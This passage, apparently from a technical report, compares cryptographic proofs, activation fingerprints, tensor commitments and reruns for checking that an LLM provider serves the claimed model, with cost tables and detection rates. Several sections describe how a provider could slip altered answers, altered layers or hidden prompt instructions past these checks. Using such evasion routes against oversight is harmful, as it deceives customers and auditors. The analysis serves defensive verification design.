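**Proving 3,000 random answers.** One GPU finishes the day's proofs in under eight hours if each Sable proof covers four answers. The provider can commit to the prompt, seed and answer with a 32-byte hash and repeat the run exactly if the auditor selects it, so the provider doesn't have to keep the activations until the audit.

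**Fingerprinting everything and rerunning 10%.** TOPLOC's fingerprints take up 8.3 kB per answer. Ong and colleagues measured a validation time of 81 milliseconds. If that is the time for 512 tokens, as Baser and colleagues assume, validating a 1,000-token answer takes about 0.16 seconds. The verifier then needs 4.4 GPU-hours a day to rerun 10% of the answers (100,000), or about two GPUs to rerun every answer. These figures assume the verifier's GPUs are always busy.

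With **tensor commitments on every answer**, committing and preparing the openings takes about 0.19 seconds per answer at the published speed, which would keep 2.2 GPUs fully busy. At zkLLM's commitment speed, the service would need about 180 GPUs for the commitments alone, more than Sable needs to prove every answer with four answers per proof.

Baser and colleagues report that tensor commitments add 880 bytes per request, but this excludes the data needed to recompute the sampled numbers. For each sampled number, the provider sends a 32-byte coefficient for every input. A feed-forward step has 5,120 inputs per token, or 164 kB of coefficients, and an attention step also needs the inputs from earlier tokens. If the verifier samples ten numbers in each of eight layers, it receives at least 13 MB per answer. A more compact encoding might reduce this.

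In the table, M marks a figure scaled up from a measurement on Llama-2-13B, and E marks one extrapolated from another model or answer length. The Sable rows assume four answers per proof.

| Design | Prover's work per day | Verifier's work per day | Data per day | Answer delay | Verdict delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM proofs of all answers | 4,600 GPUs (M) | 23 processor cores (M) | 94 GB (M) | None from proving | 13 minutes (M) | All requests, whole run |
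| Sable proofs of all answers | 105 GPUs (E) | Up to 54 cores (E) | Up to 35 TB (E) | Slower whole-number model | Under a minute (E) | All requests, whole run |
| Sable proofs of 3,000 answers | 7.6 GPU-hours (E) | Up to 3.9 core-hours (E) | Up to 106 GB (E) | Slower whole-number model | Under a minute once proving starts (E) | 0.3% of requests, whole run |
| TOPLOC on all answers, 10% rerun | 72 processor-hours (M) | 4.4 GPU-hours (E) | 8.3 GB (M) | None | 0.2 seconds once the rerun starts (E) | 10% of requests, last layer compared |
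| Tensor commitments on all answers | 2.2 GPUs (E) | 3.4 processor-hours (E) | At least 13 TB (E) | Up to 0.2 seconds (E) | About 0.2 seconds (E) | All requests, 8 of 40 layers sampled |

The verifier's time for tensor commitments is an estimate scaled up from the 12 milliseconds that Baser and colleagues report for one request, and a sample of 80 numbers could take longer. The verdict delays exclude network time and any wait for a free GPU.

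In both Sable designs, the provider must serve the whole-number model for every request, even if it proves only 3,000 answers, because it can't know which ones the auditor will select. In Solberg's tests, an ordinary 8-bit server processed the same tokens in about half the time the whole-number model took. If that ratio also holds for generation, a service that would otherwise need 23 GPUs would need about 46. In the design with 3,000 proofs, the extra GPUs would cost much more than the proofs.

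zkLLM's whole-number model has almost the same quality as the original. On a test set of web text, its perplexity for Llama-2-13B rose from 6.520 to 6.528, compared with the 8.3% rise for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B. zkLLM keeps 16 bits after the binary point, whereas Sable's matrix products use 8-bit inputs. Some of Sable's speed may therefore come at the expense of quality, although the two tests used different models and texts.

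### Three deviations

Every design quickly exposes a provider that uses 4-bit weights on every request. The provider can't produce a valid proof for the claimed model, so it fails the first time it has to prove an answer, even if the auditor selects only 3,000 answers a day.

Baser and colleagues tested providers that reported 4-bit computation as 16-bit. TOPLOC with its standard limits detected 62% of cases, and tensor commitments detected 90%. If each answer independently has a 62% chance of failing the TOPLOC check, five reruns catch the provider with 99% probability. A verifier that reruns 10% of answers would reach five after about four seconds of traffic. The designs that require the most computation have almost no advantage here over those that require the least.

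**One altered answer in a million.** Suppose a different model writes one of the million answers each day. Proving every answer will almost certainly catch it. Proving 3,000 random answers a day has a 0.3% daily chance of catching it, and a 67% chance of catching at least one altered answer in a year. Rerunning 10% of the answers has at most a 10% chance per day.

Rerunning all the answers would take two GPUs but might still miss the altered one, because the provider can get a genuine fingerprint by running the correct model over the other model's text. Tensor commitments have the same weakness if the verifier checks only the activations, since every layer of that second run is correct. With either method, the verifier also has to check the choice of tokens, as Token-DiFR does.

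Hidden instructions cause a similar problem for tensor commitments. If the provider runs the correct model on an altered prompt, each layer still follows correctly from the one before. The verifier can detect the change only by comparing the committed input with the customer's prompt, so it has to do this for every answer.

**One altered layer**
The provider adds a pattern to one layer's output in a single answer and computes the rest honestly. A complete proof of that answer exposes the change. The altered answer is certain to be proved if the provider proves every answer, but has only a 0.3% chance of being proved if the auditor selects 3,000 answers for proof.

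TOPLOC detects a changed answer only if the answer is rerun, which has a 10% chance, and the change moves the last layer's largest activations beyond the limits. In Baser and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC detected 97% of cases in which the provider skipped layers and 73% of those in which it simplified the model's weights. Combined with the 10% rerun rate, this gives an overall chance of detection between 7 and 10%. A small change aimed at a close choice between two words could pass every time.

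Checking tensor commitments with ten samples in each of eight randomly chosen layers has a 20% chance of detecting the change if it pushes all the numbers in the altered layer beyond the tolerance. The chance is 1.9% if it pushes 1% of them beyond the tolerance.

These chances are far below the 99% that Baser and colleagues report for skipped layers. The verifier can catch a skipped layer only if it selects that layer, so in those tests either the provider skipped several layers or the audit covered most of the model. They also report an average detection rate of 96.02% for other attacks, but that figure doesn't apply when the provider changes one layer and the verifier samples only eight.

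### Combining spot checks with complete proofs

The provider could combine small spot checks on all answers with complete proofs of 3,000 answers. The table shows the chance of catching one altered answer if only one layer is wrong. It assumes that the model computes in whole numbers, that selections are independent, and that the spot check takes ten samples in each of eight layers.

| Wrong numbers in the altered layer | Spot checks on all answers | 3,000 complete proofs | Both |
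|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 0.3% | 20.2% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| One number | Under 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The proofs add little when a change spreads over a whole layer, but they provide nearly all the protection against a change to a single number. If the provider makes such a change in 1,000 answers a day, the proofs have a 95% chance of catching at least one that day. With 100 altered answers a day, the chance is 26% each day and 95% over ten days. The combination still can't protect a customer who depends on one particular answer.

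### Rerunning everything and proving only disputed answers

If the weights are public, a verifier can check every answer from an integer-only model without a numerical tolerance. It runs the model over the prompt and answer in one pass and checks that each token is the only correct choice for the agreed seed. Because the arithmetic is exact, the single pass should give the same results as generating the tokens one by one.

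Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run as to compute it, so proving a million answers in groups would take 72 to 105 GPUs, compared with about two for rerunning them. By rerunning the answers, an honest verifier would catch the swapped model, the single altered answer and the altered layer if they changed even one token. It would miss a change that left every token the same, but such a change wouldn't affect the customer.

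The provider then needs to produce a proof only when it and the verifier disagree. Proving the disputed answer takes about 21 seconds of GPU time, and anyone can check the proof without the weights. A false accusation makes the provider generate a proof unnecessarily, so the verifier should have to pay for proofs that turn out to be valid. If the provider can't produce a proof by the deadline, it loses the dispute.

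This design depends on the verifier doing all its reruns. If it skips 10% of them, a single altered answer goes undetected 10% of the time, and an additional 3,000 random proofs reduce that only to 9.97%. The service operator could test the verifier by inserting deliberately wrong answers without marking them. With 100 of these a day, a verifier that skips 10% of its reruns has less than a one-in-30,000 chance of catching them all.

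A provider with secret weights would instead have to rely on zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen answers or on reruns in an enclave.

### Confirming alarms in a floating-point service

Proofs that use whole-number arithmetic can't settle disputes over answers computed in ordinary 16-bit floating point. A floating-point service can still use a strict fingerprint check, then rerun the answers that fail it for a more careful comparison.

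Suppose 100 of the million daily answers are wrong, and a strict limit catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the honest answers. The verifier then has 10,094 flagged answers, of which fewer than 1% are wrong. It reruns these with the provider's recorded settings and the same type of GPU, which takes about 27 minutes. If this second check again flags 95% of the wrong answers but only 0.01% of the honest ones, the verifier makes about 90 correct accusations and one false one.

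The error rates in this example are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. If some prompts cause unusually large rounding differences in both checks, more honest answers will fail both than calculated. The verifier would need to test for this with honest runs on the same model before the provider faced any penalty.
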